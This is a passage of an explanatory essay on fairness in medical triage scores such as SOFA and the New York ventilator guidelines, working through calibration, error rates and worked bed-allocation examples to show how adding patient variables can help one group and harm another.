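# Fairness in Medical Triage Algorithms: Does Using More Patient Information Make Them More or Less Equitable?

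## What does a triage score do, and what would make it fair?

Triage means sorting patients by priority when a hospital cannot treat them all at once. A triage score is a number, calculated by a fixed rule, that is used to rank patients for a scarce treatment. Health authorities have written such rules mostly for ventilators and intensive care beds in a pandemic, and transplant services use similar scores to rank people waiting for an organ.

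Two adults will probably die without a ventilator, and only one ventilator is free. Doctors give each patient points for how badly their organs are failing, and one patient gets 6 and the other gets 9. Under the protocol that New York State published in 2015, the patient with 6 points gets the ventilator, because a lower score suggests a better chance of surviving with it. Age, diabetes, race and postcode do not count. Any of these could become a covariate, or variable, meaning a fact about the patient that the score uses. Adding one could save more people, but it could also move the ventilator from one group of patients to another. Much of the argument over fairness in triage is about when each of these happens.

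### The SOFA score and priority tiers

The points in this example come from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Members of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine drew it up at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It covers six organ systems:

- the lungs (how much oxygen reaches the blood, relative to how much the patient breathes in)
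- blood clotting (the platelet count)
- the liver (bilirubin, a waste product that a failing liver does not clear)
- the heart and circulation (blood pressure, and the drugs that hold it up)
- the brain (how the patient responds to voice and touch)
- the kidneys (creatinine, a waste product in the blood, or urine output)

Each organ system gets 0 to 4 points, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient. The designers wanted to track organ function from day to day. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* notes that predicting death was not their main purpose, though triage planners later used the score to predict it. Hick, Hanfling and Wynia (2022) object in *Hospital Planning for Contingency and Crisis Conditions* that SOFA does not distinguish sudden kidney failure from long-standing kidney disease, so a patient with chronic kidney disease starts with a higher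 score. A rule that uses SOFA alone therefore already counts some comorbidity (chronic illness that a patient had before the present one).

The best-known American protocol built on SOFA is the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). Han and Koch, who both worked on it, summarise its main steps in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (2020). Doctors first exclude patients with conditions such as an unwitnessed cardiac arrest or burns that almost nobody survives. They give everyone else a SOFA score and use it to place them in colour-coded priority tiers, where patients in the same tier have equal priority. They score patients on ventilators again after two days, after five, and every two days from then on, and a patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to someone else.

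*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied the tiers to the records of patients at one New York hospital system in spring 2020. Every patient had received a ventilator, so the researchers knew who survived. The table shows the patients whom doctors intubated (put on a ventilator through a tube in the windpipe) during the worst two weeks.

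| Tier | SOFA score | Access to a ventilator | Patients | Left hospital alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 7 or less | first | 244 | 98 (40%) |
| Yellow | 8 to 11 | second | 161 | 50 (31%) |
| Blue | 12 or more | only if some are left over | 49 | 11 (22%) |

The Task Force's text did not assign a score of 7 to any tier. Walsh and colleagues put it in red, and the table follows them. Survival fell from tier to tier in the order the planners intended, but only the gap between red and blue was larger than chance would easily explain.

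If there are too few ventilators for everyone in a tier, the simulation draws lots. Grouping patients into tiers discards some of the information in their scores. Patients with 8 and 11 points have the same rank, while a one-point difference can put one patient in the red tier and another in the yellow. The argument for tiers is that a one-point difference in SOFA is a very weak predictor of who will live, and a rule that acted on every point would look more exact than it is.

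### Crisis standards of care, and how little hospitals used them

Crisis standards of care are official rules for allocating treatment when demand exceeds supply, and they normally go unused. American planners distinguish three levels of care, and these rules apply only at the last. In conventional care, a hospital works with its usual staff and space. In contingency care, it improvises, for instance by putting intensive care patients in a surgical recovery room, and patients get care about as good as usual. Crisis care begins when the shortage itself puts patients at serious risk. At that point, according to *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, a separate triage team is supposed to take over rationing so that the bedside doctor does not have to.

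*Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* counts 32 states that had prepared written triage procedures. Seventeen of these procedures covered critical care in general, eleven covered a specific resource (most often ventilators), and four covered hospital admission.

Far fewer states put the standards into force during COVID-19. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a US government review, found that nine state governments declared them. In 11 other states hospitals or a hospital association made the declaration without the state, and in 15 more crisis care apparently went on with no declaration at all. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022) gives names and dates:

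- New Hampshire's governor ordered activation in April 2020.
- Arizona activated its standards in June 2020.
- New Mexico did so in December 2020 and again in October 2021.
- Alaska activated its strategies for scarce resources in October 2021.
- Colorado activated standards for hospital staffing in November 2021 and for ambulance services in January 2022.
- The District of Columbia authorised its health facilities to use crisis standards in January 2022.

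Idaho activated crisis standards of care for its northern hospitals in early September 2021 and extended them statewide on the 16th (Wyoming Public Media, *Idaho Enters Crisis Standards Of Care, Region Struggles Against COVID-19 Surge*, 2021). Lists of states that activated these standards differ in borderline cases, because a state can authorise hospitals to ration care without telling them to. *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions* (Baker-White and Davis, 2021) includes only Arizona and New Mexico for 2020.

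Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a triage score kept a patient off a ventilator. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a 2021 paper from the National Academy of Medicine, reports that Arizona and New Mexico left the decision to hospitals, none of which seems to have triaged ventilators. Walsh and colleagues cite one instance of ventilator rationing in New York City in spring 2020, but it was based on the exclusion criteria, not SOFA points. Accounts also conflict on whether New York used crisis standards at all. Joseph Fins, a bioethicist quoted by the New York State Bar Association, wrote that the city did resort to them "despite public declarations to the contrary", while clinicians writing in Bioethics Today recall that hospitals never used the guidelines or committees because no legislation supported them.

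Idaho's activation of crisis standards of care allowed hospitals to give intensive care rooms to the patients most likely to survive, Fortune (2021) reported. *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (Butler, Wightman and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 23 clinicians in four states. One in Idaho said that the triage committee never met to rank patients, and that beds went to whoever came first or happened to call when one became free. A clinician in Minnesota, with two patients and one place at a long-term hospital, described choosing the patient of about 50 over the one of 80 without much thought.

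That choice used age as a variable, with no written rule, no record and no way for anyone to check the effect on older patients in general. Leaving a variable out of the official score does not keep it out of the decision if the people deciding don't use the score.

### Two baselines: first come first served, and a lottery

A triage score has to improve on some alternative, and it is usually compared with two rules that use no medical information. First come first served gives ventilators to patients in order of arrival until none remain, while a lottery gives every patient who needs one the same chance. The New York Task Force considered both rules but did not choose either.

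First come, first served is simple to run because hospitals already use it in ordinary times. But it ignores patients' chances of survival, and when they arrive is not only a matter of luck. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that poor transport, little access to care, unreliable information about the pandemic and distrust of hospitals can all delay patients. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* cites such delays as the reason planners dislike the rule. A lottery removes the advantage of arriving early. Its supporters value it because it gives every patient's life an equal claim and because no one has to trust another person's judgement.

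The arithmetic of a lottery is easy, and that makes it a useful baseline. If *V* ventilators go by lot to patients whose average chance of surviving on one is *p*, and nobody survives without one, the expected number of survivors is *V* × *p*. First come first served gives about the same number whenever the order of arrival has nothing to do with prognosis. In the New York table, 159 of 454 patients lived, so *p* is 0.35. With 244 ventilators a lottery would save about 85 people. Giving all 244 to the red tier would save 98. The score gains some 13 lives, or 15% more than the lottery, and the price is that 210 people have no chance at all. (This counts only the first allocation and ignores later withdrawals.)

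### What a rule might aim at

Whether 13 lives justify that price depends on what the rule is for. Ethicists mostly argue about four aims:

- Save the most lives. New York chose this one, and its Task Force counted only survival of the present illness, not how long the patient might live afterwards.
- Save the most years of life. A 30-year-old with a 40% chance of surviving and 50 years ahead stands to gain 20 years on average, and a 75-year-old with a 60% chance and 10 years ahead stands to gain 6. The first aim gives the ventilator to the older patient, this one to the younger.
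- Give everyone an equal chance, by lot or by order of arrival.
- Give priority to the disadvantaged. In medicine this has often meant the sickest patient first. It can also mean people whom poverty or discrimination has left in worse health.

The 2020 framework by Emanuel and colleagues, described in *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also gives priority to people, such as nurses, who can help save others. These aims can conflict. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* explains that treating everyone equally can contradict saving the most lives when patients differ in age or disability.

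Many writers think that saving the most lives has become the prevailing aim of triage. Joebges and Biller-Andorno (2020), in *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage*, described "an emerging international consensus" in guidelines from the first months of the pandemic, and *Beyond Individual Triage* calls saving the most lives a universal requirement of ethical rationing. In *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) write that "there are no egalitarians in a pandemic." They argue that equal treatment is impossible at such a scale and that failing to weigh consequences could lead to a great many deaths.

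The consensus is narrower than these statements suggest. Some ethicists still want an unweighted lottery. Those who agree on maximising disagree about whether to count lives or years of life, and civil rights law in the United States limits the use of years. People outside the committees have objected too. In September 2020 the Oregon Health Authority stopped using its crisis standards because, as Baker-White and Davis recount, they did not take enough account of the views of the state's diverse communities. The case for maximising also assumes that doctors can tell who will live. If a score sorts patients no better than chance, it saves no more of them than a lottery would, without giving them equal chances.

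### AUC and calibration

Researchers test that premise with two measures. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Suppose two patients died, with SOFA scores of 12 and 8, and three survived, with scores of 10, 5 and 4. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died had the higher score in every pair except 8 against 10, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

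*Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports an AUC of 0.77 for SOFA across several large intensive care databases, and 0.79 for SOFA-2, the update that specialists proposed in 2025. The New York tiers did far worse on the patients in the table, with an AUC of about 0.57 calculated from the counts. Grouping 25 possible scores into three bands loses some accuracy, but missing data probably reduced it more. Walsh and colleagues treated an organ with no measurement as healthy, and nearly a third of the red patients lacked three or more of the six organ scores. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same rate as in the blue tier.

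The AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients by risk. Halving every accurate prediction would make them all wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed death rates, would reveal the error. Suppose a score predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and 30 die. The score is well calibrated overall. But if 10 of the 50 patients in one group die and 20 of the 50 in another, the death rates are 20% and 40%. The score overstates the risk for the first group and understates it for the second, and the errors cancel out in the total. In a shortage, some patients in the first group would be denied ventilators they would have received under accurate predictions. Critics suspect that SOFA disadvantages Black patients in this way.

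### Three yardsticks of equity

Fairness between groups needs measures of its own, and three will do most of the work:

- Share treated: the proportion of a group's patients who receive the scarce treatment.
- Calibration by group: whether patients with the same score die at the same rate whichever group they belong to.
- Survivors by group: how many of a group's patients live under a given rule, compared with a lottery or another rule.

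Even the simplest of these is easy to misread. In the New York records, 45% of Black patients (26 of 58) were in the red tier when doctors intubated them, against 56% of White patients (105 of 187). When Walsh and colleagues simulated the whole protocol, this gap did not lead to a similar gap in treatment, because nearly all the rationing happened at the later reassessments. In the simulation, about 23% of Black patients and 26% of White patients went without a ventilator or lost one. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, and the records gave no race for a third of the patients.

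A rule can also meet one measure of fairness and fail another. Suppose there are 100 ventilators for 200 patients, 100 each from groups A and B, and a score correctly separates patients with an 80% chance of surviving on a ventilator from those with a 20% chance. Sixty patients in group A and 40 in group B have the 80% chance, perhaps because more of B's members arrive with long-standing illness.

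| Rule | Share of A treated | Share of B treated | Survivors in A | Survivors in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 50% | 50% | 28 | 22 |
| Score | 60% | 40% | 48 | 32 |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it doesn't treat an equal share of each. Although fewer of B's patients get a ventilator under the score than under the lottery, ten more of them survive. Someone who looked only at share treated would call the score unfair to B and choose the lottery, under which more of B's patients die. But the score also widens the gap in survivors between the groups from 6 to 16, so someone who cares more about that gap than about the number of survivors could reasonably prefer the lottery.

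## Why can adding a variable help one group and harm another?

In the last example, group B got fewer ventilators under the score than under a lottery, yet more of its patients survived. That was possible because the score separated patients with an 80% chance of survival from those with a 20% chance. When the chances are closer together, the same kind of score can leave B with fewer ventilators and fewer survivors than a lottery would.

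### One hundred beds, two groups

A hospital has 100 intensive care beds and 200 patients who need one, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Nobody survives without a bed. With a bed, a patient has an 80% chance of surviving, or 60% if they have a certain chronic illness. The illness affects 40 patients in A and 60 in B.

A lottery gives each group 50 beds on average. Patients in A survive at an average rate of 72% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6), so 36 of the 50 live. In B the average is 68%, so 34 live, for a total of 70.

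Now the hospital adds the illness to its score and first treats patients who don't have it. Exactly 100 patients are in this group, 60 in A and 40 in B, and they fill every bed. Eighty percent of them live, which makes 48 survivors in A and 32 in B. Total survivors rise from 70 to 80, but B has two fewer than before.

B loses because it gets a fifth fewer beds, 40 instead of 50, while its survival rate per bed rises by less than a fifth, from 68% to 80%. With these group sizes, B gains from the ranking only if an ill patient's chance of survival is less than two-thirds of a healthier patient's. That ratio is three-quarters here and was one-quarter in the earlier example. A variable that strongly predicts death can therefore help the group it pushes down the list.

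In a different group of 200 patients, age matters and illness does not. Younger patients have the 80% chance and older patients the 60% chance, and this time 60 patients in A and 40 in B are old. Ranking by age again raises total survivors from 70 to 80, but A has two fewer survivors and B has 12 more.

Finally, suppose the illness makes no difference to survival, and every patient who gets a bed has a 70% chance of living. With a lottery, 35 patients survive in each group. If the hospital still ranks by illness, A gets 60 beds and B gets 40, so 42 survive in A and 28 in B. The total is still 70, but A has seven more survivors and B has seven fewer.

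| Variable added to the score | Survivors under a lottery (A, B) | Survivors under the ranking (A, B) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illness, 60% survival against 80% | 36, 34 | 48, 32 | 70 → 80 |
| Old age, 60% survival against 80% | 34, 36 | 32, 48 | 70 → 80 |
| Illness, 70% survival either way | 35, 35 | 42, 28 | 70 → 70 |

The first and last rows have the same treatment rates, 60% of A and 40% of B, so someone who checked only those rates could not tell a variable that saves ten lives from one that saves none.

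### What more information guarantees, and to whom

The total did not fall in any of the three cases, and this holds generally when the information is correct. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) gives the standard argument for a doctor choosing between two treatments. Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients and surgery cures 50%, so everyone gets the drug. A test then splits the patients into two equal halves. In one half the drug cures 80% and surgery 30%, and in the other the drug cures 40% and surgery 70%. Giving each half its better treatment cures 75% of all patients. If the drug had been better in both halves, the test would have changed no decisions and the cure rate would have stayed at 60%.

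In symbols, let *u*(*t*, *w*) be the expected benefit of treatment *t* for patients with test result *w*. Then

E[max over *t* of *u*(*t*, *w*)] ≥ max over *t* of E[*u*(*t*, *w*)],

which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Choosing the best treatment after seeing *w* is on average at least as good as choosing one treatment for everybody.

Manski's patients do not compete for treatment, so a patient who switches to surgery takes nothing from anyone else, and neither half ends up worse off. With 100 beds, the best rule that uses the illness still saves at least as many people in total as the best rule that does not, because a hospital that learns who is ill can ignore that information and hold the lottery anyway. But one group can end up worse off, because each extra bed for A leaves one fewer for B.

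The gain depends on the number of beds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a better prediction has value only if it changes who gets treated, and that it is worth little when there is enough treatment for nearly everyone. In the illness example, the ranking saves five more people than the lottery when there are 50 beds, ten more when there are 100, five more when there are 150 and none when there are 200. B's loss follows the same pattern, going from one to two, then one, then none. An extra variable can improve a score's AUC without saving more people, and in at least one triage simulation the extra variables did not help.

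B's loss also depends on how the hospital uses the information. Suppose it reserves 50 beds for each group and, within each group, treats patients without the illness first. In A, 50 of the 60 patients without the illness get beds, and 40 survive. In B, all 40 patients without the illness get beds, as do ten with it, and 38 survive. Both groups do better than under the lottery, and the total of 78 survivors is two below the maximum. B's loss therefore came from ranking everyone in a single list rather than from knowing about the illness. However, reserving beds requires the hospital to consider group membership, which the law may forbid if the groups are, say, races.

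Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study a regulator who chooses which variables a hospital may use and a hospital that sets the rule. The regulator cares about accuracy and the gap between groups, while the hospital cares only about accuracy. If the regulator set the rule, more information could not hurt. When the regulator controls only the inputs, a ban can make sense. In the bed example, banning information about the illness moves the number of survivors in the two groups from 48 and 32 back to 36 and 34. A regulator who would accept ten more deaths to cut the gap from 16 to two would impose the ban. Few people would say they have those preferences, and the regulator has milder options, such as letting the hospital see a variable only in coarse bands. Liang and colleagues also prove that once the hospital may use group membership, banning any other variable that bears on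 the decision makes every regulator who cares about accuracy and the gap worse off.

### The case against leaving variables out

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) goes further, and its model does have a fixed number of places. Fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that lead to a good outcome, but group membership makes no difference once every feature is known. A simple rule leaves out some features, so it treats some people who differ as if they were the same. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule there is another that is never worse on accuracy or on the disadvantaged group's share of the places, and is better on both for at least some number of places.

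The proof relies on finding members of the disadvantaged group who are better than their lump's average, or members of the other group who are worse. In the bed example, a lottery puts all 200 patients into one lump with an average survival chance of 70%, but B's 40 patients without the illness have an 80% chance. If the hospital treats those 40 first and draws lots among the other 160 patients for the remaining 60 beds, the expected number of survivors rises from 70 to 72.5 overall and from 34 to 45.5 in group B.

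This does not contradict the first row of the table. According to the theorem, some better rule exists, but it is not the plain ranking by illness, which reduces B's survivors by two. The better rule may use group membership, as this one does, and it can hurt the other group. Here, A's survivors fall from 36 to 27.

Their second result is more worrying for anyone who wants to protect a group by leaving variables out of the score. If the hospital doesn't know who has the illness, group membership helps predict survival, because 72% of A's patients survive and 68% of B's do. A hospital that knew each patient's group and aimed only to maximise survivors would give all 100 beds to A. This would save 72 people instead of 70, but nobody in B would survive. If the score includes the illness, group membership adds no information about survival. Part of the argument over using race as a predictor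 is about what race stands in for when other facts are missing.

### When hospitals record a variable less accurately for one group

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows who is ill. This assumption fails in an example from Liang and colleagues, where medical records are more accurate for high-income patients than for low-income ones.

Suppose that A and B are equally healthy, with 50 ill patients each, and that the illness again cuts survival from 80% to 60%. A's records are accurate, but B's patients see doctors less often, so their records show ten ill patients as healthy and ten healthy patients as ill. With 100 beds, the hospital treats the 50 patients in each group whose records show no illness. Of these patients, 40 survive in A and 38 in B.

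A hospital that knows about the errors can treat B even worse. It calculates that an A patient with a clean record has an 80% chance of surviving, while a B patient with a clean record has a 76% chance because some of B's clean records are wrong. If there are only 50 beds, all of them go to A, even though the two groups are equally healthy and the hospital's estimates are correct.

Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, prove a general version for selective colleges. True ability has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, but the college's information about group B is noisier. The college corrects perfectly for any bias in the averages. What it can't correct for is the noise, so it pulls its estimates for B's applicants closer to the overall average, and fewer of them stand out. If ability has variance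 σ², the estimates for a group have variance

σ² × *P* / (1/σ² + *P*),

where *P* is the total precision of the information about that group (the sum of one over the noise variance of each item). Take σ² = 1, with *P* = 4 for group A and *P* = 1 for group B. The estimates then have variance 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. If the groups are the same size and there are places for a fifth of all applicants, about 23% of A and 17% of B get in.

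Whether poor records help or harm a group depends on how scarce beds are. Garg and colleagues assume there are places for fewer than half the applicants. With 150 beds in the hospital example, the noise helps group B. A B patient whose record shows the illness has a 64% chance, because some of those records are wrong too, and so goes ahead of an ill patient in A with 60%. Groups lose most from poor records when beds are scarcest. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) also describes how, when a resource is very limited and predictions are uncertain, gaps in prediction quality can turn into large gaps in who receives it.

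A hospital that records a variable badly for B should not necessarily drop it. Garg and colleagues also allow for applicants who never took the test and so can't apply where a college requires it. Dropping the test then lets more of B apply, but it leaves the college with less information about applicants, which can hurt B more if the college's other information about B is also poor. In their model, dropping the test raises B's share of places only if the proportion of B with access to it is below some threshold. In simulations calibrated to data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure in some realistic cases and worsened every measure in others.

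The variables in a triage score differ in a similar way. A hospital can measure the blood pressure of everyone who arrives, but a diabetes diagnosis appears in the record only if a doctor has made one. Adding the diagnosis is therefore riskier than adding blood pressure for a group with little access to doctors, even if the two predict death equally well.

### When the score predicts the wrong thing

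A score can also accurately predict something other than what planners care about. The best-known medical example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This was not intensive care triage, but places were limited and health systems used the score to decide who came first.

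The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

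The score did not use race. It used insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, which the developers treated as a measure of need. It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. A score that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are, and more variables would only help it predict cost better.

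Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on the same inputs to predict different targets, then using each model to identify the riskiest 3% of patients.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the riskiest 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% |
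| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% |

Changing the target, meaning what the algorithm predicted, nearly doubled the Black share without adding or removing any variables. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a mix of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

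Death in hospital is a better target for a triage score than cost, but it does not fully solve the problem. Some patients in past records may have died because they arrived late or received worse care. A score trained on those deaths would count the effects of poor care as a poor prognosis and give similar patients less chance of a bed.

### When there are too few patients to learn from

A hospital with a small sample could easily make the mistake in the last row of the first table, where the illness predicted nothing. Suppose doctors compare 20 patients who have an illness with 20 who do not, when 70% of both truly survive. In roughly one such comparison in nine, chance alone will make the ill patients look at least 20 percentage points worse. The hospital would expect to gain ten lives, as in the first row, but would get the result in the last row, where B loses seven people with no gain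 in the total. With 200 patients on each side, an error that large would almost never happen.

The problem grows with every variable, because the model must estimate each one's effect from the same patients. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) describes the usual result, overfitting, in which a model with too many predictors for its data learns chance patterns in its sample and does worse on new patients. Even a sample of the recommended size doesn't guarantee good performance, because the recommendation concerns average performance, and a single model can perform much worse than average.

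Small groups are harmed most, and harm to them is also the hardest to detect. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) discusses a model that a health system used during the pandemic to help decide whether to move a patient to a hospital set aside for COVID-19. The researchers wanted to check its errors by race and age together, but they only had enough patients to divide them by race into White patients, Black patients, and everyone else. The model probably worked differently for different people in the third group, but averaging hid any differences. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with models that predict a quantity rather than a yes or no. The usual guidance on sample size ignores how precise each patient's prediction is, and very imprecise predictions can make a model less useful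 and less fair.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A hospital could avoid all three problems and still be accused of bias, because a score can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. This dispute became famous over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its defenders replied that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups.

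The first version of the bed example has the same conflict. Even with a bed, patients without the illness have a 20% risk of death and patients with it have a 40% risk. These figures are right in both groups, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Yet patients who would survive with a bed are much more likely to be turned away in B than in A. Because they have the illness, 36 of the 68 such patients in B (53%) miss out, compared with 24 of 72 in A (33%).

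Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is almost unavoidable. They asked for three things at once:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Patients who die have the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who survive have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions generalize equal error rates. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same death rate or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

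A short calculation shows why. Let *d* be a group's death rate. If the score is calibrated, the average predicted risk in the group is also *d*. That average is made up of the average score of the patients who die, *m*₁, and the average score of those who survive, *m*₀, in proportion to their numbers:

*d* = *d* × *m*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *m*₀.

If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for two different values of *d*. That happens only when *m*₁ = 1 and *m*₀ = 0, which means the score gives a risk of 100% to everyone who will die and zero to everyone who will live.

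No triage score comes near perfect prediction, and Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can meet the fairness conditions approximately only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' death rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement. So unequal error rates are weak evidence that a particular variable is unfair, since any imperfect but calibrated score will have them wherever death rates differ. Poor calibration within a group is better evidence, because it means the score is wrong about that group's risk.

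A hospital can still choose to equalise the errors. In the bed example, reserving 50 beds for each group does this almost exactly, with 44% of the patients who could have been saved missing out in both groups. This saves two fewer lives, because ten patients in A with an 80% chance give up their beds to ten patients in B with a 60% chance. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend for or against such a trade-off.

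### Net benefit, group by group

Neither calibration nor error rates measure how much good a score does. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a measure that does, and it can compare groups that started out in different health. For a group of *N* people it is

sNB = 1 − π + (λ / *N*) × (TP − *t* / (1 − *t*) × FP).

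Here π is the share of the group who would develop the disease without treatment. TP (true positives) is the number of people the score selects who would have developed it, and FP (false positives) is the number it selects who would not have. λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. The threshold *t* is the risk at which the benefits of treatment just equal its drawbacks, so *t* / (1 − *t*) sets how heavily each needless treatment counts.

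Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 would develop diabetes, and a score selects 200 people for a prevention programme, including 60 of those 100. With the values that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use for diabetes, λ = 0.58 and *t* = 15%, the group's figure rises from 0.900 to about 0.920, which is equivalent to about 20 more healthy people per 1,000. The usual formula for net benefit leaves out 1 − π, the share who would stay healthy without treatment, so it gives every group zero when nobody is treated, even if some groups are sicker than others.

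A population's figure is the average of its groups' figures, weighted by size. If places are unlimited, the health service can therefore use whatever works best for each group without trading one against another, and the total will also be the best possible. The researchers tested this on diabetes in UK Biobank, a large British health study. With no programme, the figure per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White people and 9,380 for Asian people. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435. Leaving ethnicity out lowered the Asian group's figure by 32. Choosing 5% of people at random narrowed the gap, but only by making both groups worse off.

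This changes when places are limited. The researchers' models would have selected just under 5% of people for lung cancer screening, so the researchers tested limits of 3% and 1%. Under a limit, the health service can select the people at highest risk wherever they live, or it can set a lower risk threshold for people in the most deprived fifth of the population. The researchers traced the options between these that could not be improved for the deprived group without lowering the total benefit, which economists call a Pareto frontier. At the 3% limit, moving from the end with the highest total benefit to the end that most favoured the deprived group raised that group's benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall benefit by 0.8 per 10,000.

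Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe the overall loss as very small, but they measure it across the whole population, while the gain is measured only within the deprived group. A gain of 4.2 per 10,000 in a fifth of the population is about 0.84 per 10,000 of the whole. The deprived group's total gain is therefore about equal to the population's net loss, and everybody else loses about twice that amount. The estimates for the smallest groups are also rough, because only 1.6% of the people in the diabetes data were Black and 2.1% were Asian.

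The same frontier exists for the hospital with 100 beds. Ranking patients by illness saves 48 people in A and 32 in B. Each bed moved from a healthier patient in A to an ill patient in B adds 0.6 of a survivor to B and takes 0.8 from A, so the total falls by 0.2. After about 11 beds have moved, each group has about 39 survivors, and the total is just under 78. The lottery, with 36 survivors in A and 34 in B, is not on the frontier, because other rules save more people in both groups. But a hospital that isn't allowed to use group membership can't apply most of those rules, and has to choose somewhere between the lottery and the plain ranking. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note that a health service can also avoid the trade-off by paying for more places. With 200 beds, 72 people in A and 68 in B would survive whichever variables the score used.

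## Does adding age to an organ-failure score make triage fairer?

The hospital in these examples knew every patient's chance of survival. A real hospital has to estimate it, and most American protocols rely on the SOFA score, which leaves out age. How much adding age could help depends on where SOFA's predictions are wrong and for which patients.

### The same score, different death rates

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, asked whether Black and White patients with the same SOFA score had the same risk of death. They used records of 111,885 intensive care stays by 95,549 patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients accounted for 15% of the stays. For each stay, the researchers took the worst reading for each organ in the 24 hours before and after admission to intensive care,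 which is about when a triage team would have to decide.

The two groups had almost the same scores, with a median of 4 in both and the middle half of each group between 2 and 6. But among patients with scores good enough for the top tier, Black patients died less often. The researchers checked this under three published protocols, which set different cutoffs for the top tier.

| Protocol | Scores in top tier | Deaths, White patients | Deaths, Black patients | Odds ratio | Black stays wrongly ranked down in a severe shortage |
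| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.65 | 2,601 (15.6%) |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 0.70 | 1,501 (9.0%) |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 0.73 | 1,086 (6.5%) |

The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who live. An odds ratio of 0.65 means that a Black patient's odds were about a third lower than those of a White patient in the same tier at the same hospital. SOFA therefore overestimated Black patients' risk of death relative to White patients'.

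For the last column, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients only, until the Black and White patients who qualified for treatment had equal odds of death. This took a two-point increase. They then counted the Black patients who qualified only because of the higher cut-off. A severe shortage here means only the top tier gets treatment.

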